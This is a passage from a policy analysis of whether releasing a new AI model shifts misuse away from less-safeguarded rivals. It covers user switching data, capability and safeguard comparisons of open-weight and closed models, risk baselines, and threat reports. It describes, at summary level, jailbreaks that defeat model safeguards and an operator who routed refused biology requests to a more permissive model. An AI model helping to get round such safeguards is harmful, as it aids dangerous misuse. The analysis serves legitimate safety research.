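However, the Azure figures are weak evidence about competition between developers, because they count models. A firm that uses GPT-4 and GPT-4o appears to use several models, although both are OpenAI's, while a firm that uses GPT-4o on Azure and Claude through Amazon appears to use only one. The apps in Fradkin's data could choose among every developer's models, and they commonly used several at the same time.

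In April, 34.4 per cent of the businesses Ramp covers paid Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI, but only 50.6 per cent paid for AI at all. At least 16.1 per cent must therefore have paid both, which is nearly a third of the businesses that paid for AI. This rough estimate leaves out Google and other providers.

### People who use chatbots for themselves

The OpenRouter and Azure studies cover firms and app developers, but accidents such as bad medical advice mostly happen to people using chatbots directly. Researchers know much less about how those people choose a chatbot.

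*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025. The 170 who gave complete answers had used an average of 2.83 companies' chatbots in the previous six months, and 82.4 per cent had used at least two. Most of those who had changed their main chatbot had switched from ChatGPT, including 18 of the 21 who moved to Gemini and 11 of the 14 who moved to Claude. These switches are more direct evidence of diversion between developers than anything in the OpenRouter studies.

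The sample is small and unusual. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit, and four in five respondents used AI daily. People who have only used ChatGPT are unlikely to answer such a survey. Respondents who used two chatbots in six months also may not use both regularly.

People also said they chose Claude for the quality of its answers, ChatGPT for its interface, and Grok for its content policy. The two most common complaints about chatbots generally were content filtering and made-up answers. So some users choose a chatbot because it refuses less. A release with stricter safeguards gives these users a reason to stay away, and their conversations may carry the most risk.

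Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used votes from a website that shows people two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. Models differed consistently in ability and in tone, readability and formatting, and people cared about both. Caoui estimated how much consumers gained as models improved between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater capability accounted for 71 per cent of the gain for coding, while tone, readability and formatting accounted for about 44 per cent of the gain for practical guidance.

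Two equally able models are therefore closer substitutes for a programmer than for someone who wants advice. Caoui notes that after OpenAI released GPT-5, it brought back the less capable GPT-4o because users missed its style. If people prefer an older model to a newer one from the same company because of its style, a competitor's safer chatbot may have trouble drawing them away from one they like.

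### The withdrawal of June 2026

Removing a model from the market should show the effect of a release in reverse. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both for everyone, as it explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls about 18 days later, and Zafar (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, that Anthropic was restoring access.

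Anthropic's response to the order resembled premise 1. The company understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass.

No published data track Fable 5's users after 12 June, so it is not known how many moved to rivals, returned to older Claude models or did without.

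*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on OpenRouter's daily counts, comes closest to answering this question. It reports that Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7 to 17.6 per cent between the week of the launch and the last week of June, and that most of the loss went to GLM, the Chinese developer Z.ai's model family. Multiplying the published shares by the weekly totals gives a different impression. GLM's share appears as zero for the first two weeks, but its daily counts show some use, which the table includes.

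| Trillions of tokens a week | 2–8 June (before Fable 5) | 9–15 June (launch and withdrawal) | 23–29 June (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Google | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Xiaomi | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| MiniMax | 2.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Tencent | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| All models | 24 | 29 | 32 |

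Anthropic lost about 0.3 trillion tokens a week after the withdrawal, while GLM gained about 1.7 trillion. Even if every token Anthropic lost went to GLM, that would explain less than a fifth of GLM's growth. Anthropic was still handling more tokens than before Fable 5 came out. The Chinese developer MiniMax lost almost three times as much as Anthropic although nobody had banned its models, so changes of this size evidently happen without a ban.

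Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. Its use would probably have grown quickly whatever happened to Anthropic, so a before-and-after study can't attribute that growth to the order alone.

Payment data conflict on whether Anthropic or OpenAI led in June. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points that month to 42.4 per cent, while OpenAI's stayed almost level at 39.5 per cent. But Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, based on another payment company's card records, describes Anthropic as retaking the lead from OpenAI in July, which implies that OpenAI was ahead in June. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a Financial Times report, attributes a dip in Anthropic's revenue growth in June largely to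 the restrictions.

All of this could be true if Anthropic kept its customers but they spent less than they otherwise would have. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most expensive model and every other Claude model stayed available, so a customer who went back to an older Claude would still count as a customer but would bring in less money. That would match the 2025 releases, in which Claude models mainly replaced one another, but the figures would also fit if customers had moved some of their work to OpenAI.

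The removal of Fable 5 was in any case a poor test, because the model had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for most firms to build it into anything. When it returned, Anthropic capped its weekly use and automatically transferred some tasks to an older model. Ramp found that it made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic over the following month. If its share of Anthropic's tokens on OpenRouter was similar, removing it would have displaced roughly one per cent of the platform's weekly use, and ordinary fluctuations would have hidden where that use went.

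A withdrawal also makes diversion look larger, and market expansion smaller, than they were at the launch, since some people who take up AI because of a new model keep using AI when they lose it. Fable 5 was ahead of its rivals when it came out, so even a perfect record of what its users did would be better evidence about leading models than about the comparable ones that the substitution claim concerns.

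### Whose use the records cover

Programming makes up almost half of the use on OpenRouter, and role-play and technology questions make up about 15 per cent each. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established, and Ramp's data cover American businesses. Findings from these groups may apply to the risk of code with security flaws, but they don't transfer easily to the risks for someone asking a chatbot about chest pain.

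Counting tokens also distorts estimates of diversion, because a coding agent can use millions in an afternoon while a person in a mental health crisis might type a few hundred words. A release could take almost no tokens from a rival but many of the conversations where a safer answer matters, or the reverse. Applying the harm formula would require measuring diversion separately for each kind of use.

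The records contain almost no information about people who want to cause harm. Lisk's finding that few customers switch from closed to open-weight models when prices change may not apply to attackers, because a refusal from a closed model gives them a reason to switch, and on a marketplace such as OpenRouter they can use open-weight models through the same account.

A developer could get much better evidence at its next launch by running a randomized experiment, which Demirer and colleagues could not do. It could open the new model to a random half of its business customers a few weeks before the rest, and a payment company such as Ramp could compare how much each half spent with rivals. Both halves would face the same market growth and the same launches by other companies, so these would not bias the comparison. The comparison would cover only businesses that already pay the developer, and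 would miss new customers, people on free plans and anyone who pays a rival from another account.

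## Tests of whether a model is comparable and better safeguarded

The substitution claim depends on a rival model being about as capable as the new one and less well protected. Counting the users who switch can't establish either point, but researchers can test both by giving the models the same tasks and recording which tasks each model completes and which it refuses. Most published comparisons involve open-weight models, because anyone can download and examine them.

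### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years. The company could not monitor or withdraw the model after release, so it gave more weight than usual to what gpt-oss would add to the models people already had. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests of this.

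Because people who download gpt-oss can remove its refusals, OpenAI also tested a version it had altered to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure computing budget who could not have trained such a model from scratch.

They compared this version with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's own closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in making a known biological threat.

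The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in written procedures and attack planning. The altered model beat o3 by one point on the knowledge test and did worse on the other three tests. It was generally stronger than the open-weight rivals, but usually not by much. It was level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek at spotting mistakes in procedures, and within the margin of error of all three rivals on attack planning. Its one clear lead over them was on a new set of troubleshooting questions about procedures that don't appear online. On four more tests, run with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek.

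In cybersecurity, the altered model scored below o3 on every test. It solved slightly more professional-level hacking puzzles than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available from open-weight models, but would not significantly advance it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

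OpenAI altered gpt-oss but not DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen, so it probably underestimated what the same attacker could do with those models. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking also came out too late for the SecureBio tests, so gpt-oss's lead of 3 to 5 points is over DeepSeek alone. Testing those two models could not have lowered the best rival's score. Both flaws probably make gpt-oss look more dangerous, relative to its rivals, than it was. OpenAI's conclusion about biology is therefore better supported than the uneven comparison suggests.

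The cybersecurity result is weaker evidence for the substitution claim, because the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3. Their tests show that gpt-oss was poor at hacking by the standards of August 2025, but they don't show whether it was better than the open-weight models attackers already had.

o3 is also an awkward yardstick. The public could use it only through OpenAI, which kept its refusals and monitoring in place. For the biology tests the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. If those safeguards mostly worked, a downloadable model that matched o3 would give attackers something new.

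A model whose average score is no better than its rivals' may still add risk if it leads on one kind of question. Jones and colleagues' experiment on combining models suggests that an attacker with access to every model can use the best one for each step. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their model's rank changed from test to test and that some margins of error were several points wide. They also left out other differences between models, such as how easy each one is to run.

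### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review its methods. METR worked from an early draft with results for a different OpenAI model, o4-mini. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR counts eight. METR considered six urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five. OpenAI only partly met the sixth, which was to state clearly what would put a model in the High category. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't say what they were or how it had chosen them.

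Part of OpenAI's case is that the altered gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, and that o3 was below the High threshold. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, which puts it close to that threshold. People outside OpenAI can't tell how close without knowing what the threshold is.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its account. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

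Even so, few developers have compared their models with rivals' this carefully. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.ai, notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

### Judging a rival from outside

OpenAI could download its rivals' open-weight models and run any test on them, but a developer that compares its model with a closed rival sees only the finished product. Williams and colleagues divide the comparison into three steps. They were writing about companies that want to lower their safeguards to a rival's level, but a company that makes the substitution claim has to take the same steps.

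1. Find out whether the rival's model has reached a dangerous level of ability.
2. Find out whether the rival's safeguards are equivalent to its own.
3. Show that its decision would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

Developers find it difficult to judge the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model required them. To assess a rival's model, a company may have to rely on what the rival has published, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

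A developer's description of its model can differ substantially from the results of an outside test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2, its June 2026 open-weight model, roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in coding ability. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test written by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

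The result also depends heavily on the choice of test, as these scores from CAISI's report show.

| Test (score, %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

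GLM-5.2 looks comparable to the leading American models on maths and science questions, where every model scores near the top of the scale. On building attacks, which is much closer to the danger at issue, it scores little more than half as much as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. A developer that wanted to call GLM-5.2 comparable to its own model could find tests to support the claim.

CAISI measured the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which a competitor normally can't do. But companies sometimes cooperate on such tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

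Testing whether a model is better safeguarded is harder than testing whether it is comparable, because safeguards are less visible than abilities. Companies keep some of them secret, and the precautions a developer takes before release may not show in the model's answers. Two companies can also achieve the same protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to judge anyone else's reliably.

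Mistakes in these two steps can easily favour the company that makes them. Overrating a rival's abilities makes premise 1 look true, and underrating the rival's safeguards makes premise 2 look true. Williams and colleagues think bias and competitive pressure could lead companies to overrate their own safety measures and underrate those of others.

For step 3, a company has to decide what counts as a meaningful rise in risk and know whether attackers can already find and use the rival's model. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that no company's safety framework explained how it would carry out any of the three steps.

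### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models have the least durable safeguards, so a closed developer that wants to show it is safer than a rival would prefer to be compared with them. Premise 1 also requires those models to be about as capable as the developer's own.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published its first measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

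AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network with no active defenders. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had previously found that open-weight models trailed by six to ten months for most of 2025.

Other evaluators rate GLM-5.2 similarly. CAISI found its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts it in a similar range to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of a long attack but failed to finish it.

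The gap is smaller for general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, roughly the difference in score between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch's separate cyber index and places Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months and Epoch's October estimate of six to seven come from different tests, so they don't show that the cyber gap has widened.

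Premises 1 and 2 must hold for the same rival, which has to be both equally capable and less safe. Given these figures, a developer at the frontier will have trouble finding one. The models with clearly weaker protection are open-weight, and they are several months behind at hacking. The models that match a new frontier release are closed, and their developers also use filters and monitoring.

A company below the frontier can more easily show that its model is comparable to rivals' models and better safeguarded. If its new closed model is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3, attackers already have that ability without effective safeguards. A frontier release also becomes easier to justify over time, because open-weight models catch up after about half a year. Until then, an attacker could get the same ability elsewhere only by evading another closed developer's safeguards. AISI treats this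 interval as time for defenders to prepare. The interval may get shorter or longer, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Price also matters, especially to attackers who make many attempts. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For some crimes, a weaker model at about a seventieth of the price may be more useful.

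A model can also be dangerous when it is less capable than the leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000 each.

### Whether rivals are less safe

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a software attack with no stated purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. None of the 31 publicly known methods CAISI tried for hijacking an AI agent worked on it.

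SaferAI, a safety non-profit, reached a harsher verdict than CAISI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. AISI's staff also met little resistance from the open-weight models they tested. The most likely reason SaferAI's result differs from CAISI's is the wording of the requests, since a model trained to refuse openly malicious requests may still help with the same work when the request doesn't mention a victim.

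These refusal rates matter little for people who run GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so CAISI describes its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model. Most ordinary customers use a version hosted by a company, which can add its own filters. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and did not test Z.ai's service. Its findings support premise 2 quite strongly for determined attackers, but they are weak evidence about the typical customer and no evidence about harms such as bad medical advice.

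Closed rivals also differ in how well their safeguards work. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another safety non-profit, found hundreds of attacks that defeated the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, each working on many kinds of request. A developer whose safeguards resist such attacks better would have a reasonable case for premise 2 when compared with those two models. Closed developers can fix such weaknesses once they know about them, so a comparison may be out of date within weeks.

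#### Precautions by open-weight developers

During 2026 it became harder to assume that open-weight rivals take no precautions. In August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, describe a staged release in which security partners tested the model before the company offered wider access and then published the weights. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but by November it had helped write one for open-weight developers generally.

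Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model in October, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material.

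Unlike refusal training, filtering the training data has some effect on people who download the model. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable protections for open weights, because users can't restore an ability the model never learned. But users can still supply the missing information themselves. Filtering also doesn't always lower a model's scores. OpenAI cut the amount of biology data in gpt-oss's early training by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut.

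Moonshot's cuts removed only about a sixth of the progress they were meant to limit. The company's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks. Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points.

Moonshot made the cut because it did not want to raise the limit of what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent of the tasks, so the full version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have raised that limit and the released version did not. Moonshot thus applied the same reasoning as the substitution claim, but it released a less capable model to make premise 1 true. This rule holds the limit in place only if every open-weight developer follows it, because one developer that breaks it raises the limit for all the others.

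Governments may also restrain rivals. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story.

On present evidence, a developer can say with some confidence that many open-weight rivals remain less safe against deliberate misuse than the leading closed models. The gap varies with the model, the month and the kind of harm, so a developer that relies on premise 2 needs new tests for each release.

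### Choosing the baseline

Moonshot's figures also show how much the choice of baseline can change the answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 4.7 percentage points fewer hacking tasks than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, so by that comparison its release added nothing to what open-weight models could do. But it solved 47.7 points more than Moonshot's own Kimi K3. Neither figure measures risk directly, but a company could give very different impressions depending on which one it reported.

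A comparison with rivals' current models uses a post-AI baseline. Murray and colleagues instead use a pre-AI baseline. They estimate the risk without AI from historical frequencies and reports of past incidents, and experts then check the estimates.

The no-AI baseline does not change when rivals release new models, but it can't show whether withholding a particular model would make a difference. It also becomes harder to measure as fewer people work without AI. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control of an AI system has no such baseline, because the risk would not exist without AI.

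*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use. Many keep the option of comparing themselves with rivals, and Williams and colleagues found signs of this option in at least six of the 13 safety frameworks published by October 2025.

#### How small increases add up

Suppose that all existing AI models cause 100 units of expected harm a year. A company releases a model that raises the total by 5 per cent, to 105. A second company measures its own model against this new total, finds that it would also add 5 per cent, and releases it, raising the total to 110.25. After ten such releases the total is 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163, an increase of 63 per cent, although no company reported an increase of more than 5 per cent.

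| Release | Total risk | Increase over the models before it | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 110.3 | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | 127.6 | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 162.9 | 5% | 63% |

Suppose ten releases each add 5 per cent to the total harm, which starts at 100 units. If every company had a rule against adding more than 10 per cent, all ten releases would comply, even though the first two together raise the total by more than that. The harm added also grows while the percentage stays the same, from 5 units for the first release to 7.8 for the tenth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

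The risks of real releases would not add up so neatly, because a company can retire a closed model. Risk creep is likely to be worse with open-weight models because they stay in circulation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, as in the example.

A framework that warns about risk creep can still contribute to it. Tse and colleagues caution that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound into large ones, and they advise developers to review their thresholds regularly. They also recommend the most intensive checks for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter ones for models well below it. An open-weight model with a given ability to do harm therefore needs fewer checks each time the closed frontier advances, although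 the ability is just as dangerous as before.

#### The case for comparing with rivals

Defenders of the post-AI baseline can argue that a release decision should depend on what the release changes in a world that already includes rivals' models. Tse and colleagues accept that if an open-weight model only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain, it adds minimal risk. Safeguards also require money and time, and Williams and colleagues see why a company might ask what it gains by paying for safeguards that barely make the world safer. They add that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about their likelihood.

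Under a similar principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. But regulators oversee that rule, and it stops companies from making safety worse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

They also doubt that the argument would always succeed in court. They imagine someone who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. The example fits several comparable AI models better than a single safer one, because no mine protected its workers better than the others.

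#### Reporting both baselines

Developers can use more than one baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* considers existing models a useful comparison but not a sufficient one, and also recommends measuring what people can do without AI. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues similarly advise open-weight developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, to guard against risk creep.

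With each release, a developer could publish both the increase over rivals' current models and the increase over a fixed starting point, such as the technology of 2023. In the example above, the tenth company would report 5 per cent over its rivals and 63 per cent over the start. The smaller figure better indicates what its own release would change. The larger one would show governments and the other nine companies that they have a problem no single release explains.

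The fixed figure would be harder to produce, and companies might estimate it differently. Williams and colleagues think risk creep is especially likely if no regulator or other body monitors the total. A public institute that already tests many developers' models, such as AISI or CAISI, could maintain one estimate for all of them to cite.

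## Records of misuse, copying and theft

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish threat reports about people they have caught using their models for crime, espionage or propaganda. The reports show how some attackers behave when several strong models are on sale. Together with the companies' complaints about copying and theft, they also help to test two objections to the fourth premise: that a released model's abilities spread to others, and that every additional developer could lose control of a dangerous system.

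### Offenders who use several models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly catching people who seemed to use more than one AI model. OpenAI had broken up more than 40 networks since February 2024 but did not say how many of them seemed to use several models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) profiles 30 operations in hacking, propaganda, surveillance and conventional weapons that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. At least seven involved, or probably involved, a model other than Claude. The true number is probably higher, because Anthropic learns about another model only if the offender mentions it, the offender's code reveals it or somebody else reports it.

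OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describe similar behaviour. The table lists eight of the clearest cases.

| Offender | Reported by | Other model | How the company knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence campaign called A2Z | OpenAI | Claude | Anthropic published a report on the same group |
| Russian propagandists | OpenAI | Unidentified video generator | They used ChatGPT to write prompts for it |
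| Chinese-language phishing group | OpenAI | DeepSeek, perhaps never used | They asked ChatGPT about it |
| Person linked to Chinese police | OpenAI | DeepSeek and Qwen, run locally | The person's own status reports mentioned them |
| China-linked spying group | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Claude and OpenAI's models | The group used software that pools accounts |
| Kenyan political marketer | Anthropic | ChatGPT | OpenAI sent a tip |
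| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Anthropic | Unidentified, run locally | The consultant used Claude to design the system around it |
| Chinese weapons researcher | Anthropic | Unidentified, run locally | The researcher connected it to software built with Claude |

The companies could identify the other model with confidence in only three of these cases, all involving closed American models, and in two they needed another company's report or tip. Google had the same difficulty with criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a mass scale. It was confident that they had used AI to find and exploit the flaw and believed the model was not Gemini, but did not say which model it was.

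People who combine models in this way probably gain something by it, so one of the conditions under which a comparable release would leave misuse unchanged is not met. But for someone who already has accounts at three developers, another comparable model is mainly useful as a replacement after a ban. Its developer also adds another team of investigators, and in the A2Z and Kenyan cases it took two companies to make the connection. The release's net effect on these offenders therefore depends on how closely the developer monitors its users and whether it shares what it finds.

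### After a refusal or a ban

The clearest case of an offender turning to a less protected model involves biology. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not operate. The service's developers had arranged for a competitor's model to answer sensitive requests that Claude refused.

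Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days and kept sending biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and the same research could help to develop vaccines. Under premise 3, a better-protected model would draw risky use away from a weaker rival. Nearly the opposite happened here, because the operator kept using Claude for ordinary work and the rival received the requests that Claude had refused.

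Another researcher was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so all of the researcher's exchanges took place on two older and smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the two models gave mostly clerical help. A developer that releases a well-protected model while still selling a less protected one may therefore divert some dangerous requests to its own older product.

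A refusal had less effect in OpenAI's Chinese police case. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the politician Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching posts online, none of which seemed to come from its models. The posts attracted almost no attention, and the most-viewed image on one site had 108 views.

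Other offenders stayed with the model that had refused them and asked for less. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist used claims from anonymous sources instead. That is still propaganda, but it is less dangerous to the people who would have been named. A safer model can reduce the harm from an offender who doesn't look for another model.

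Some offenders seem to prefer well-known closed models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts attacking American technology policy. OpenAI blocks access from China, and Chinese open-weight models would have been easier to get. OpenAI said it could not tell why the groups had chosen an American model. Google found that some criminal services advertised as independent AI models secretly relied on commercial ones. If offenders choose a model for its quality or reputation, a safer new model with a good reputation can attract some of them and then stop them.

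No company has published the share of its banned users who reappear on a rival's service, and measuring it would require companies to match their records. They already exchange tips about particular cases, so a joint count for a sample of bans seems feasible, and it would be more useful to this debate than another collection of striking examples.

### Misuse that no company sees

The published cases are a small and unusual sample. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). That total includes people banned for breaking its commercial terms or using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, so it isn't a count of attackers. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report and says they are not typical. Developers also can't report misuse they haven't noticed.

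AI companies also see little of what happens after someone misuses their models. Once an influence campaign goes live, Anthropic loses sight of it and relies on public research and other companies' data. OpenAI often has only a scammer's own messages as evidence of how much money the scam made.

The biggest gap in these records is misuse of downloaded models. Tse and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't observe how people use them, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular case to its source. An open-weight developer can therefore publish almost no threat reports about downloaded copies, however much harm they do. Comparing companies by their published cases would make the most closely monitored models look the most dangerous.

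For the same reason, the records can't show how much misuse a safer closed release prevents. If 100 attackers switch from a downloaded model to a closed one that blocks them, the closed model's developer sees 100 new offenders, but nobody sees the drop in misuse of the downloaded model. Nobody sees whether the attackers return to the downloaded model after being blocked, either.

A ban also can't undo help that a model has already given. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs a local model on local computers, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account. A group in Yemen used Claude to write missile guidance software and had already built an offline simulation toolkit when Anthropic banned the group. A newcomer that detects misuse slowly can therefore enable lasting damage even if it eventually catches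 every offender.

### Copying by distillation

Distilling another company's model means sending it many questions, recording the answers, and training a second model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the steps of a solution, the second model can also learn how to approach problems.

Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a rival's model without permission usually breaks the rival's terms of use. The copy also lacks some of the original's safeguards, because filters and monitoring run on the rival's computers.

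In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's research that September, the company's researchers denied deliberately training their R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that web pages used to train its base model contained text written by OpenAI's models.

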